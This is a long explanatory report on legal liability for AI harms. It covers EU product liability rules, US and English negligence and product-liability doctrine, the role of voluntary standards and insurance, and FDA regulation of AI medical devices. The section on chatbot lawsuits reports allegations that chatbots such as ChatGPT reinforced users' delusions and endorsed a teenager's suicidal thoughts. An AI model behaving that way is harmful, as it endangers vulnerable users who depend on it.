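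The BDI, the main federation of German industry, objected that the new rules shift a balanced system against manufacturers and invite abusive lawsuits, according to the German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister des Bundestags, 2026). The federation asked for a narrow interpretation and better protection of trade secrets. The concern about trade secrets has some basis, because a competitor could support a lawsuit to learn how a product works. But the claimant must first show that her claim is plausible, and the court can restrict who sees the disclosed documents.

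### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission also proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have made it easier to obtain evidence about AI systems and to prove that someone's fault caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the economy more competitive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

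The argument continued in the European Parliament in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist member, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a new liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. She said that if a phone charger explodes at home, everyone would hold the manufacturer liable, and compared AI to that case. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a complete rulebook. The Socialist member Brando Benifei discussed the gaps the withdrawal left, and how hard it is to assign responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI system, in an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

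The comparison with a phone charger is a weak argument for a new law, because the Product Liability Directive already covers an AI product that physically injures someone at home. The problem with Kokalari's reply is that the AI Act mainly tries to prevent harm and gives injured people no general right to compensation.

The stronger argument for a new law is that the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover some kinds of harm. A job applicant rejected by biased software has to rely on discrimination law or national rules on fault, without the Directive's new presumptions. A small business that loses money because an AI system fails also has to rely on other law without those presumptions. The immediate victim of last summer's Hugging Face hack was a company, and companies cannot claim under the Directive. Even an individual who lost private files in such an incident might not succeed with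 a claim, because OpenAI could argue that it had not yet put the system on the market.

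## Standards as evidence in American and English negligence cases

American and English courts can hold an AI company liable for carelessness without any AI statute. To decide what a careful company would have done, they look at evidence such as industry practice and voluntary standards. The leading American case on how much weight such evidence deserves is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932.

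A business can be negligent even when it follows its industry's common practice. Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats liable after a storm sank the barges the tugs were towing along the Atlantic coast. Neither tug had a working radio, so the crews missed weather reports that would have warned them. Few rival tugs carried radios either. Hand accepted that common practice is usually prudent, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so courts must have the last word on what care requires.

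Courts treat industry custom as evidence of what reasonable care requires, because it often reflects what an industry has learned from experience. Custom is not conclusive, because if it were, an industry could lower its own duty of care by neglecting a precaution while its customers bore the losses. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, point out that AI customs are too new to reflect much experience, so courts have less reason to defer to them.

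### The Hand formula

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed the test for negligence as a formula. A company should take a precaution if the burden of taking it (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < PL. Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so P is best read as the amount by which the precaution would reduce the probability of harm.

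Suppose an AI safety standard recommends testing warehouse robots around crouching workers. The test and any repairs it leads to would cost the manufacturer $40,000. They would cut the chance that one of its robots crushes a worker's hand from 5% to 2%. Such an injury would cost $2 million in medical bills, lost earnings and suffering. The benefit is 0.03 × $2 million, or $60,000, which is more than the $40,000 cost, so a manufacturer that skips the test is careless. A second round of testing that cost another $50,000 and cut the chance from 2% to 1% would be worth only $20,000, so the formula would not require it.

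The standard helps a court estimate the values in the formula. It shows that a test for the hazard exists and that specialists considered the hazard serious enough to test for, and an expert can estimate what the test costs. But a manufacturer that follows a standard can still be careless if the standard leaves out a cheap and useful test.

Courts can rarely do this calculation so precisely, and P, the probability of harm, is especially hard to estimate for AI failures that have never happened. Two honest experts could easily disagree by a factor of 100 about how much a precaution would lower it. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and could prevent a $10 billion disaster. If it lowers the probability of the disaster by 1 in 1,000, its expected benefit is $10 million and the company should take it, but if the reduction is only 1 in 100,000, the expected benefit is $100,000 and the company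 may skip it.

### Custom, private standards and statutes

Custom is what companies in an industry do, while a private standard may describe that practice or be stricter. An injured worker can use a strict standard to argue that the whole industry is behind, as the tugboat owners were. In an ordinary negligence case, custom and private standards are both evidence that a jury can accept or reject.

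A statute can have a stronger effect through the doctrine of negligence per se. A court can treat a company's breach of a safety statute or regulation as carelessness in itself, without asking what a reasonable company would have done. This applies only if the law was meant to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm she suffered. The classic New York case, *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), involved a law that required lights on vehicles at night. Some states, however, treat a breach only as evidence of carelessness.

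In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a man practising medicine without a licence injured a patient. New York's highest court refused to infer that he had been careless, because the missing licence did not show that he had treated her badly. An AI company that fails to file a report with a regulator could make a similar argument if its robot later injures someone, unless the report would have helped prevent the accident.

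Negligence per se works best with specific rules, such as a regulation that requires a robot to stop within half a second. Under a general duty to keep a workplace safe, the court must still decide what safety requires. Breaching a private standard can count as negligence per se if a regulator has written the standard into a binding rule.

### Compliance in American product liability

American product liability law distinguishes manufacturing, warning and design defects. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, and a warning defect if better instructions or warnings would have prevented the harm. To decide whether a design is defective, some courts ask what consumers would expect, and others ask whether the product's risks outweigh its benefits. Many also ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the injury.

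The American Law Institute's influential summary of this law, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, treats compliance with safety rules much as the EU's new Product Liability Directive does. A product whose design or warnings violate a safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks that the rule addresses. A court may consider compliance as evidence that the product was safe, but can still find the product defective. This provision concerns statutes and regulations, so a company that followed only a voluntary standard is in a weaker position.

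States disagree about whether jurors should hear about compliance at all. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (2023) that a manufacturer can't use compliance with regulations or industry standards to defend its design in a strict liability case. It reasoned that "compliance evidence does not prove any characteristic of the product" and instead draws attention to the manufacturer's conduct. California's Supreme Court took a middle position in *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), allowing evidence of industry custom for limited purposes, such as showing what an alternative design would cost.

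The Pennsylvania court's reasoning seems too broad for a test standard, because a robot's score in a collision test describes the robot itself. The reasoning applies much better to an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which concerns the company's conduct, and that conduct is not supposed to matter in strict liability.

### What 107 court decisions show

Hurwitz and Lu's article in a Columbia University law journal surveys how American courts have handled technical standards. The cases came from searches of the legal database Westlaw that combined terms such as "industry standard" and "liability" with "negligence" or "design defect". Hurwitz and a research assistant read the results and kept the 107 that discussed standards in a relevant way. Many involved physical products such as ladders, forklifts and bicycle helmets.

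The survey is not a random sample, and it leaves out cases that settled without a reported decision. Hurwitz also gave ChatGPT his outline and case summaries and had it look for further patterns and write a first draft of the analysis. He revised the draft, but two different cases still have the same database number in the footnotes. The general patterns are therefore more reliable than the account of any single case.

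The article groups the cases by what the parties were trying to prove:

| What a party used the standard to prove | How courts tended to respond |
|---|---|
| The company had a specific legal duty | Reluctant, unless the law had adopted the standard |
| The company was careless or the product defective | Treated the standard as relevant but not conclusive |
| A safer design was feasible | Often receptive, even if the standard came out after the product |
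| The industry knew of a danger at the time | Cautious about standards published later |
| The injured user was at fault | Wary of misleading jurors into thinking the standard bound users |
| The company's safety claims were false | Willing to compare the claims with the standard |
| The company deserved punitive damages | Usually counted compliance in its favour |

Compliance with a standard almost never decided a case, and a breach was rarely enough by itself to prove negligence. Most exceptions came from legislation, such as state statutes that presume a product safe if it meets certain federal standards.

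A standard's publication date affected what courts let it prove. In *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeals court let an expert rely on a later standard to show that a safer design had been feasible. In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), Mississippi's Supreme Court held that a 1975 engineering standard could not by itself prove what the industry widely knew in 1974. If a standards body publishes a test for crouching workers in 2028, a worker injured by a 2025 robot could use it to argue that the manufacturer could have run such a test. But the worker would need other evidence, such as earlier accident reports, to show that the manufacturer should have known about the danger.

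Courts also considered whom a standard was written for. Some refused to apply workplace safety rules to manufacturers because the rules are addressed to employers. The same dispute is likely in AI cases, where one company may build the model, another may build the application, and a third may use it. A standard for model developers may be of little help in deciding what a hospital should have done.

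Hurwitz and Lu were most surprised by how often the parties disputed what the jury should hear. Judges decide whether expert witnesses may testify, and standards help them assess whether an expert's method is reliable. An expert who applies a recognised test step by step is more likely to be allowed to testify than one who only names a standard. Hurwitz and Lu expect AI standards to matter first in these decisions about expert testimony, because jurors can't easily judge for themselves whether a company trained or tested a model properly.

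### Garcia, Raine and the other chatbot suits

Lawsuits over chatbots show how these rules might apply to AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her teenage son became attached to it and died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge refused, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech and allowed the main claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas in its messages. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed her reasoning. Hurwitz and Lu warn that early settlements like this may slow the development of the law.

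Whether a chatbot is a product affects what a family suing over it must prove and which standards are useful as evidence. If it is a product, the family can bring a strict liability claim, and the dispute is about the chatbot's design and warnings. If it is a service, the family generally has to prove carelessness, and the dispute centers on the company's testing and monitoring. Companies can argue that a chatbot is a service because it runs on their servers, customers subscribe to it and it changes constantly. Families can reply that people use it like any other consumer product.

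A California couple filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* alleges design defects and inadequate warnings, each under both strict liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the parents also allege that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

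If that is true, it could be stronger evidence than any published standard. It would show that a precaution was feasible with technology OpenAI already had, which makes the burden in the Hand formula look small. OpenAI could answer that a copyrighted text is much easier to recognise than a person in danger, and that abruptly ending a conversation with such a person might do harm.

OpenAI argues in its defence that Adam broke ChatGPT's terms of use. The family's lawyer called this "disturbing" and said that Adam had used the chatbot as its makers had programmed it to work, as Metz reported for Bloomberg. The courts in the Columbia survey were wary of treating private guidance as binding on users. Terms of use are a contract, which gives them more weight than guidance, but their force against a 16-year-old is doubtful. If OpenAI expected teenagers to break the terms, a careful company in its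 position might have designed the chatbot with that in mind.

After the suit, OpenAI announced parental controls and alerts when teenagers are in distress. American courts usually exclude evidence of later improvements when it is offered to prove negligence, because admitting it could discourage companies from making improvements. Courts may admit the same evidence to show that a safer design was feasible.

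On 3 February 2026 a San Francisco judge brought together *Raine* and similar suits in the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports twelve cases, with allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. In April a federal judge allowed a separate suit over a murder and suicide to continue alongside the state cases, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Both rulings were procedural, and neither decided whether ChatGPT is a product.

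OpenAI has also denied owing a duty to people its users attack. It asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). If a court agrees that a company owed no duty, the negligence claim fails before the court considers whether the company followed a standard.

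California statute AB 316 now prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability merely because the system acted autonomously (Yao, 2026, *Acting with AI*).

### When a company's own policy becomes evidence

Most AI companies publish safety policies, which courts generally treat as relevant but not as the legal test. If a company followed its policy, that is some evidence of care, while ignoring it suggests that the company knew about the risk and had a way to reduce it.

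Some claimants go further and argue that the policy created a duty. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim for "negligent undertaking" alongside the usual product and negligence claims. Under this doctrine, someone who volunteers to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly. Hurwitz and Lu note that courts typically require claimants to show that someone relied on the promise or that the undertaking increased the risk. A general statement that a company follows best practice is therefore unlikely to be enough. A promise to alert parents when a child is in danger would be a better basis for a claim, because it might lead parents to watch less closely.

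This could encourage companies to write vague policies or none at all, although a company without a policy would find it hard to show that it took care. California also now requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. Those frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, so a company that followed one would still have to show what it did to protect a suicidal teenager.

### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

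English courts have decided few cases about harm caused by AI. In July 2026 a group of senior legal figures tried to reduce the uncertainty with a statement entitled *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The group, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, has the backing of the Ministry of Justice, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, a leading judge, chairs it. The statement does not bind any court. It may still be influential, because courts have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, according to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*. (The law firm's head of AI advice served on the expert group behind the statement.)

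The taskforce concluded that existing English law can deal with most harm from AI. When the parties have a contract, it will usually settle who pays, and negligence will cover most other cases. Strict product liability plays a smaller part because in England it generally doesn't cover stand-alone software.

A&O Shearman's *AI liability* summarises the statement's account of who owes a duty of care. A radiologist owes the same duty to a patient whether or not she uses AI to read a scan. The developer of her software may also owe one if it knew, or should have known, that the software made harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to notice. The developer of the general-purpose model on which the software is built is unlikely to be liable for uses it could not foresee.

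A hospital can be liable even if it took every reasonable step. The taskforce's example is an NHS trust that uses an outside company's diagnostic tool. The trust's duty to protect its patients is "non-delegable", so it may have to compensate a patient harmed by a fault in the tool. It could then seek a contribution from the developer. If the tool were the skin-cancer software, the developer's certificates would not protect the trust from the patient's claim, but the developer's test results could affect how the two divide the compensation.

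To decide whether a defendant was careless, courts are likely to consider industry guidance, expert evidence, and how the defendant chose and tested its model. The taskforce considers a professional likely to be negligent if she fails to investigate a new AI tool properly or to oversee its output. She might also be negligent if she refuses to use AI when a competent colleague would have used it. The taskforce's statement, quoted in Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*, bases that judgment on any rules or guidance from professional bodies and on expert evidence.

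Professional guidance can carry more weight in England than industry custom did in *The T.J. Hooper*. Under the *Bolam* test, from a 1957 medical case, a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) confirms that the test still applies to clinicians who use AI. Judges can reject a professional practice that has no logical basis, but rarely do.

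Courts probably won't defer to AI developers as they do to doctors, because AI engineers don't belong to a licensed profession with its own disciplinary system and long experience of what works. Hurwitz and Lu make this point about American courts, and it seems equally strong in England. An AI standard may therefore give a better defence to a doctor who uses a diagnostic tool than to the company that built it, especially if her professional body has adopted the standard.

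The statement also gives companies a reason to keep good records. A claimant must normally show that she would have escaped harm "but for" the defendant's carelessness, which can be difficult if nobody knows why an AI system acted as it did. If the defendant failed to record or keep relevant information, a court may draw inferences against it or view the claimant's evidence more generously. Experts could rerun the system with different inputs or safeguards to test whether the harm would still have happened. A standard that requires detailed logs could help either side.

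The taskforce suggests in its statement that a developer that issues safety updates may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care. This could discourage updates, much as negligent undertaking claims could discourage safety policies. A&O Shearman thinks the risk is small, because withholding updates makes harm more likely and so may be careless. The firm doubts the taskforce's comparison of general-purpose AI with kitchen knives, whose makers are not usually liable for stabbings. A misused model could do far more damage than a knife, and the developer can often keep adding safeguards after release.

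### Do voluntary standards already have legal force?

Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force" through negligence law. By contrast, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) that certification will almost never decide an American negligence case, because courts will weigh the costs and benefits of further precautions.

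The two positions are compatible if "legal force" means influence on a court's decision. The Columbia survey supports the claim in this limited sense, because courts regularly admit standards as evidence. It does not support the claim that companies must follow voluntary standards, or that following them makes companies immune from lawsuits. *The T.J. Hooper* also weighs against treating standards as decisive, since Hand refused to let the industry's own benchmark settle the case.

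Trout and colleagues expect American courts to refer to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework more than to ISO/IEC 42001. Courts already prefer NIST's cybersecurity framework to the corresponding ISO standard, apparently because it is free, public and issued by a government body. The prediction is reasonable, but NIST's AI framework leaves companies to decide how much risk to accept. A claimant can use it to show that a company should have assessed a risk. It will be less helpful in proving that the company should have run a particular test or achieved a particular result.

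Legislatures can give certification a stronger effect, for example by making it a defence, and some American states have tried this. Without such a law, a company buys a certificate mainly for its value as evidence and its effect on customers and insurers.

### Why insurers still want certificates

Insurers must decide whom to cover and at what price before any court has ruled. Trout and colleagues report that most AI risk currently falls under policies that don't mention AI, so insurers have neither priced nor measured it. They can use a recognised standard to compare applicants quickly and identify which safeguards to look for. Clyde & Co expects evidence of testing and oversight to become more important when insurers assess English businesses.

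Standards can also make court decisions easier to predict. One ruling that careful companies must take a new precaution could increase the expected claims against thousands of policyholders at once. A widely used standard gives judges and juries a common reference point, which may make such sudden changes less likely. Even if a court gives the certificate little weight, the audit produces test results and records that the insurer can use to defend its customer. The claimant's lawyer can ask for those records too, so they help only if the company acted on what the audit found.

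Insurers would learn more from standards that measure performance. Trout and colleagues compare how four standards treat "hallucinations", or false statements that an AI system presents as fact. ISO/IEC 42001 does not mention them. NIST's generative AI supplement recommends ways to measure and reduce them. The Cloud Security Alliance's scheme covers them only through a general control on invalid output. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, requires specific safeguards, and certification depends on passing outside tests that are repeated every quarter. Trout and two of the colleagues disclose that they work for the company that maintains AIUC-1. The comparison still shows a real weakness in management-system standards, because an insurer needs to know how often a system fails as well as who is responsible for fixing it.

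American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with fires caused by electrical equipment. Its standards were voluntary, but some later became part of binding codes. For example, in 1996 it introduced a standard for devices that cut the power when they detect dangerous sparking, and the national electrical code required such devices from 1999. AI standards would need revising much more often, because a model can change substantially within months.

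Certification can also harm a company, because its insurer may have grounds to refuse a claim if the company misstates its certification or lets it lapse. A worker injured by the company's robot could then win damages that the company cannot afford to pay.

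## AI medical devices at the US Food and Drug Administration

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used private standards in its reviews of medical devices for decades. A company that follows a standard the FDA recognizes can submit less evidence before it sells a device. But following the standard doesn't protect the company from injury claims. That protection depends mainly on how the device reached the market.

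American device law sorts products into three classes by risk. Most class I devices can go on sale without an FDA review. Most class II devices need clearance under section 510(k) of the device statute, for which the maker must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, for which the maker must show that the device itself is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials. If a device has no predicate but its risks are manageable, the maker can request a De Novo classification, and later devices can cite the first one as their predicate. Software with a medical purpose is generally a device, although Congress has excluded some tools that support doctors' decisions.

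### How recognition works

Since 1997, section 514(c) of the statute has provided for the FDA to recognise standards. The FDA's *Recognition and Withdrawal of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2020) explains that recognising a standard means identifying it as one that manufacturers can cite to meet a legal requirement. The FDA looks for standards bodies with open procedures, balanced membership and an appeals process. Anyone can propose a standard for recognition. If the FDA recognises only part of a standard, it lists the clauses it has left out and gives its reasons.

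If the company that makes the skin-cancer software wants to sell it in the United States, it can sign a declaration of conformity to IEC 62304, a recognised standard for developing medical software, instead of describing its development practices in detail. According to FDA training slides, the company thereby attests that it has met all the standard's mandatory requirements and done all the testing on the finished device. It must keep the supporting data for two years after clearance or for the device's expected design life, whichever is longer (PolicyRisk's *Title 21, §360d*).

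The FDA must generally accept the declaration, but it can ask for the data at any time and reject the declaration if the data don't support it. Falsifying a declaration is illegal. The company may instead prove the same point without using the standard.

FDA recognition of a standard has less legal effect than the EU's presumption of conformity. The FDA accepts that the software meets IEC 62304, but its reviewers still decide whether the software is substantially equivalent to its predicate, and they need evidence of how well it detects cancer.

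### The recognised standards for AI software

The most important recognised standards for AI software were written for medical devices or medical software in general. The FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) encourages companies to consider three of them:

- ISO 14971 covers risk management. The maker identifies hazards, estimates and controls the risks, and checks that the controls work.
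- IEC 62304 covers the software's life cycle, from planning and design to maintenance.
- SW91 provides a common way to classify software defects.

The FDA has also recognised a few documents written specifically for AI. The first was a 2022 report from AAMI, an American association that writes standards for medical technology, on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning (AAMI (2023)). In February 2026 the FDA added AAMI's CR515, on cybersecurity risks unique to devices that use machine learning, in *Modifications to the List of Recognized Standards, Recognition List Number* (2026). CR515 is a "consensus report", which takes less time to write than a full standard. AAMI said threats to AI systems were developing too quickly for the slower process.

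ISO/TS 24971-2, an international document on machine-learning risk, followed in June 2026. It covers data management, unwanted bias, training and testing, but does not change the requirements of ISO 14971 (ISO (2026)). When the FDA next updated its list in August, the additions included 31 new dental standards, but neither ISO/TS 24971-2 nor anything else specific to AI.

A 2024 article in the National Law Review concluded from the FDA's database that the agency was "not yet investing enough time and energy" in recognising standards for digital health and AI. The August list is consistent with that criticism, but the FDA can only recognise standards that exist, and standards bodies have had far longer to write them for dentistry than for digital health and AI.

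None of these documents sets a minimum accuracy for software that looks for skin cancer. The FDA can set binding requirements for a type of device through "special controls", which usually accompany a De Novo classification. For example, the FDA first classified software that analyses images from a swallowed capsule camera in December 2023, and published an order for it on 30 November 2026. The special controls have applied since the 2023 classification, and every later device of the same type must meet them. They address risks that include algorithm failure and false positives, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026).

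### ISO 13485 becomes a binding rule

Recognised standards are voluntary, but a company must follow a standard that the FDA has incorporated into a regulation. The main example is ISO 13485, a management-system standard for medical device companies that covers matters such as design, suppliers, complaints, corrective action and records. The FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) made the 2016 edition of ISO 13485 part of the binding quality rules on 2 February 2026.

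The FDA concluded in *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) that the ISO requirements were, as a whole, "substantially similar" to its own earlier quality rules, and it wanted companies to follow the same system in several countries. Under the statute, a device made in breach of the quality rules is "adulterated" even if it works perfectly. The FDA can send the company a warning letter, seize the device or go to court.

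IntuitionLabs' *FDA QMSR ISO 13485 Inspection Playbook* points out that an ISO certificate does not replace an FDA compliance inspection. Inspectors can now read internal audits and management review minutes, which the old rules generally kept from them. This gives them better evidence of what managers knew, but it might also make some companies' audits less candid.

The FDA adopted the 2016 edition of ISO 13485 through its usual rulemaking procedure, and a new edition from ISO would not bind anyone until the FDA amended its regulation. *Say Good Bye to cGMPs and Hello to ISO 13485*, from Reed Smith, a law firm that defends device makers, is therefore only partly right to complain that the FDA no longer drafts its own quality rules or has to follow the usual procedure for making them. Having to amend the regulation makes incorporated standards slow to update. The quality rule took effect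 two years after publication, whereas in 2026 the FDA replaced dozens of recognised standards with newer editions by publishing two notices.

### Approving updates in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI software, because a manufacturer may want to retrain its model several times a year. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without another submission.

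The FDA issued its current guidance on these plans for AI software in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the guidance covers the contents of a plan, the company's labelling and quality duties, and the changes that still need a new submission. A plan has three parts: a description of the changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

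Suppose the FDA clears the skin-cancer software with a plan that lets the company retrain it on photographs from new phones. The company must test each new version on 2,000 photographs that it never uses for training, of which 400 show cancer and 1,600 do not. The plan sets three limits:

- The software must detect at least 90% of all the cancers.
- It must correctly clear at least 78% of the harmless spots.
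- It must detect at least 88% of the cancers on dark skin, of which the test set contains 80.

The first retrained version detects 372 of the 400 cancers (93%) and clears 1,296 of the 1,600 harmless spots (81%). But it detects only 68 of the 80 cancers on dark skin (85%), so the company can't release it under the plan, even though it passes both overall limits. The company could train the software on more photographs of dark skin and try again, or ask the FDA to review this version separately.

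The second version detects 72 of the 80 cancers on dark skin, or 90%, and passes. But with only 80 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 81% to 95%, so the true rate could easily be below the limit. If the plan required the whole interval to be above 88%, the company would need more than 1,000 cancers on dark skin to pass with the same detection rate. The company should also replace the test photographs from time to time, because a team that keeps adjusting its software until it passes the same test may end up fitting the software to that test.

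The plan would not let the company extend the software to another disease or offer it to patients when the FDA had cleared it only for doctors. Those changes alter what the device is for, so they need a new review. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes that a company planned in its original assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

Unlike most AI standards, a plan of this kind sets numerical limits for a particular product, and a regulator agrees to them. But few companies use one. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Approved AI Medical Devices List* puts the share of new AI clearances with an authorised plan at 10.2% in 2025. Companies may find it hard to predict their changes, or may not want to commit to limits that their next version could miss.

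### *Lohr*, *Riegel* and injured patients

The device statute prevents states from imposing safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. Manufacturers argue that this also blocks injury claims, because a court that awards damages for a dangerous design in effect requires a safer one. The Supreme Court has ruled differently on this for the two main routes to market.

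In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a woman needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed. She blamed a defective wire, which the FDA had cleared under section 510(k). The Court let her claims proceed, reasoning that the FDA had checked whether the device was equivalent to an older one rather than whether it was safe, and had not required any particular design. The Court noted that an average 510(k) review took 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval.

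In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a surgeon widening a patient's artery inflated a balloon catheter with premarket approval beyond the pressure on its label, and it burst. The Supreme Court held that federal law barred the negligence and strict liability claims before it. The FDA had approved this specific design, and the maker could not change it in ways that affected safety without permission, so a jury that demanded something safer would be adding to the federal requirements.

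Patients can still bring a "parallel" claim if the maker broke a federal requirement and the same conduct breached a state-law duty. For example, a patient could sue if the maker departed from the design that the FDA approved. But the Supreme Court held in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) that federal law bars claims for defrauding the FDA, so a patient can't sue merely because a company filed a false declaration of conformity.

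Almost all AI devices have taken the 510(k) route. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (2026) counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's public list of AI devices on 5 September 2026.

| Route | Entries | What the maker must show | State injury claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | 1,553 (96.2%) | Substantial equivalence to a predicate | Largely open under *Lohr* |
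| De Novo classification | 40 (2.5%) | That general rules and any special controls make a new type of device reasonably safe and effective | Not settled by the Supreme Court |
| Premarket approval | 21 (1.3%) | That the device itself is safe and effective | Mostly barred under *Riegel* |

The FDA warns that the list is incomplete, and some devices appear more than once because they received several authorisations. But the proportions have been stable. In July 2025, 96% of the list's 1,247 entries had taken the 510(k) route, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*.

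Suppose the skin-cancer software misses a tumour on a patient with dark skin. If the FDA cleared the software under section 510(k), she can argue that a careful company would have tested it on more people like her. The company can offer its declarations of conformity as evidence of care, and the court will weigh them like other evidence of compliance. The clearance may not help the company much. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld a judge's decision to exclude evidence of 510(k) clearance from a surgical mesh trial, because the clearance had little bearing on safety and might mislead jurors.

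If the software had premarket approval, the same argument would probably fail, because it would require a test that the FDA did not. She might have a claim against her doctor, but to recover from the company she would need a parallel claim. The change control plan could support one, because if the company released the version that detected only 85% of cancers on dark skin, it broke a limit that the FDA had approved to protect patients like her.

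The quality rules are a less certain basis for a parallel claim. In 2010 one federal appeals court accepted claims based on breaches of the old rules, while another rejected such claims because the rules were too general. Now that ISO 13485 is binding, breaching it violates federal law. But its requirements are also general, so the disagreement is likely to continue.

Special controls could reduce the protection that *Lohr* gives patients. *Lohr* allowed claims to proceed partly because the FDA had set no specific requirements for the pacemaker wire. In *Papike v. Tambrands* (1997), an appeals court barred a claim about the warnings on tampons, which are class II devices, because an FDA regulation specified what the warnings had to cover. A maker of AI software could similarly argue that a special control on testing bars a claim that it should have tested differently. The argument would be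 strongest where the control is detailed. If the control requires only "appropriate" testing, a jury could still decide what was appropriate.

The *Riegel* decision has a reasonable basis, since the FDA considers everyone who might benefit from a device, whereas a jury sees only the patient the device injured. But the agency relies mostly on the maker's evidence and decides before the device is in wide use, and its approval can leave an injured patient with no compensation. The case for barring claims is weaker for AI software than for a catheter, because the software may perform differently when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating different patients. This is a small problem for now because few AI devices have gone through premarket approval. Federal vehicle safety rules, which have no equivalent of premarket approval, raise a different preemption question.

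### How much evidence clearance requires

Critics argue that 510(k) clearance lets AI devices reach patients with too little clinical evidence. The maker compares its software with a predicate device, which may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older one. After several such steps, the newest device may differ considerably from the last one tested thoroughly on patients.

RAPS (2025) reported on a study of all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list up to August 2024. For almost a quarter of them, the public documents stated that the company had done no performance study. IntuitionLabs describes a later study of 1,357 devices, which found that only three had been evaluated for outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital.

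These figures come from public documents, which can leave out evidence that the FDA saw. A laboratory test may be enough for some of the software, which does fairly simple work such as making a scan clearer. But the lack of data on patient outcomes is a weakness for software that influences diagnosis. A program can find more tumours without helping patients if the additional tumours are harmless or if doctors ignore its warnings.

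The FDA replies that the listed devices have met its requirements, "including a focused review of the devices' overall safety and effectiveness", which covers whether the studies were suitably diverse (AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*). This answers the suggestion that nobody checked the devices, but not the critics' main complaint that the requirements aren't demanding enough.

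In January 2025 the FDA proposed more detailed expectations in draft guidance on AI devices. The draft recommends test data that represent the intended patients, and suggests clinical validation at three or more US sites in different regions. It also calls for companies to monitor performance after sale. A company that followed the draft would probably notice if its skin-cancer software worked badly on dark skin. Trade groups objected that a "one-size-fits-all approach" could overburden makers of lower-risk devices, and at least one asked for a revised draft.

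The objection is partly right, since software that sharpens a scan does not need the same study as software that diagnoses cancer. But the FDA could match the amount of evidence it asks for to the risk without dropping the recommendations. The guidance is still a draft as of December 2026. Finalising it is one of the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

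### Generative AI

Generative AI is harder to fit into this system because it can answer almost any question, and may answer the same question differently each time. After the FDA published a discussion paper on the subject in August 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that the FDA paper is neither draft nor final guidance and contains 26 questions.

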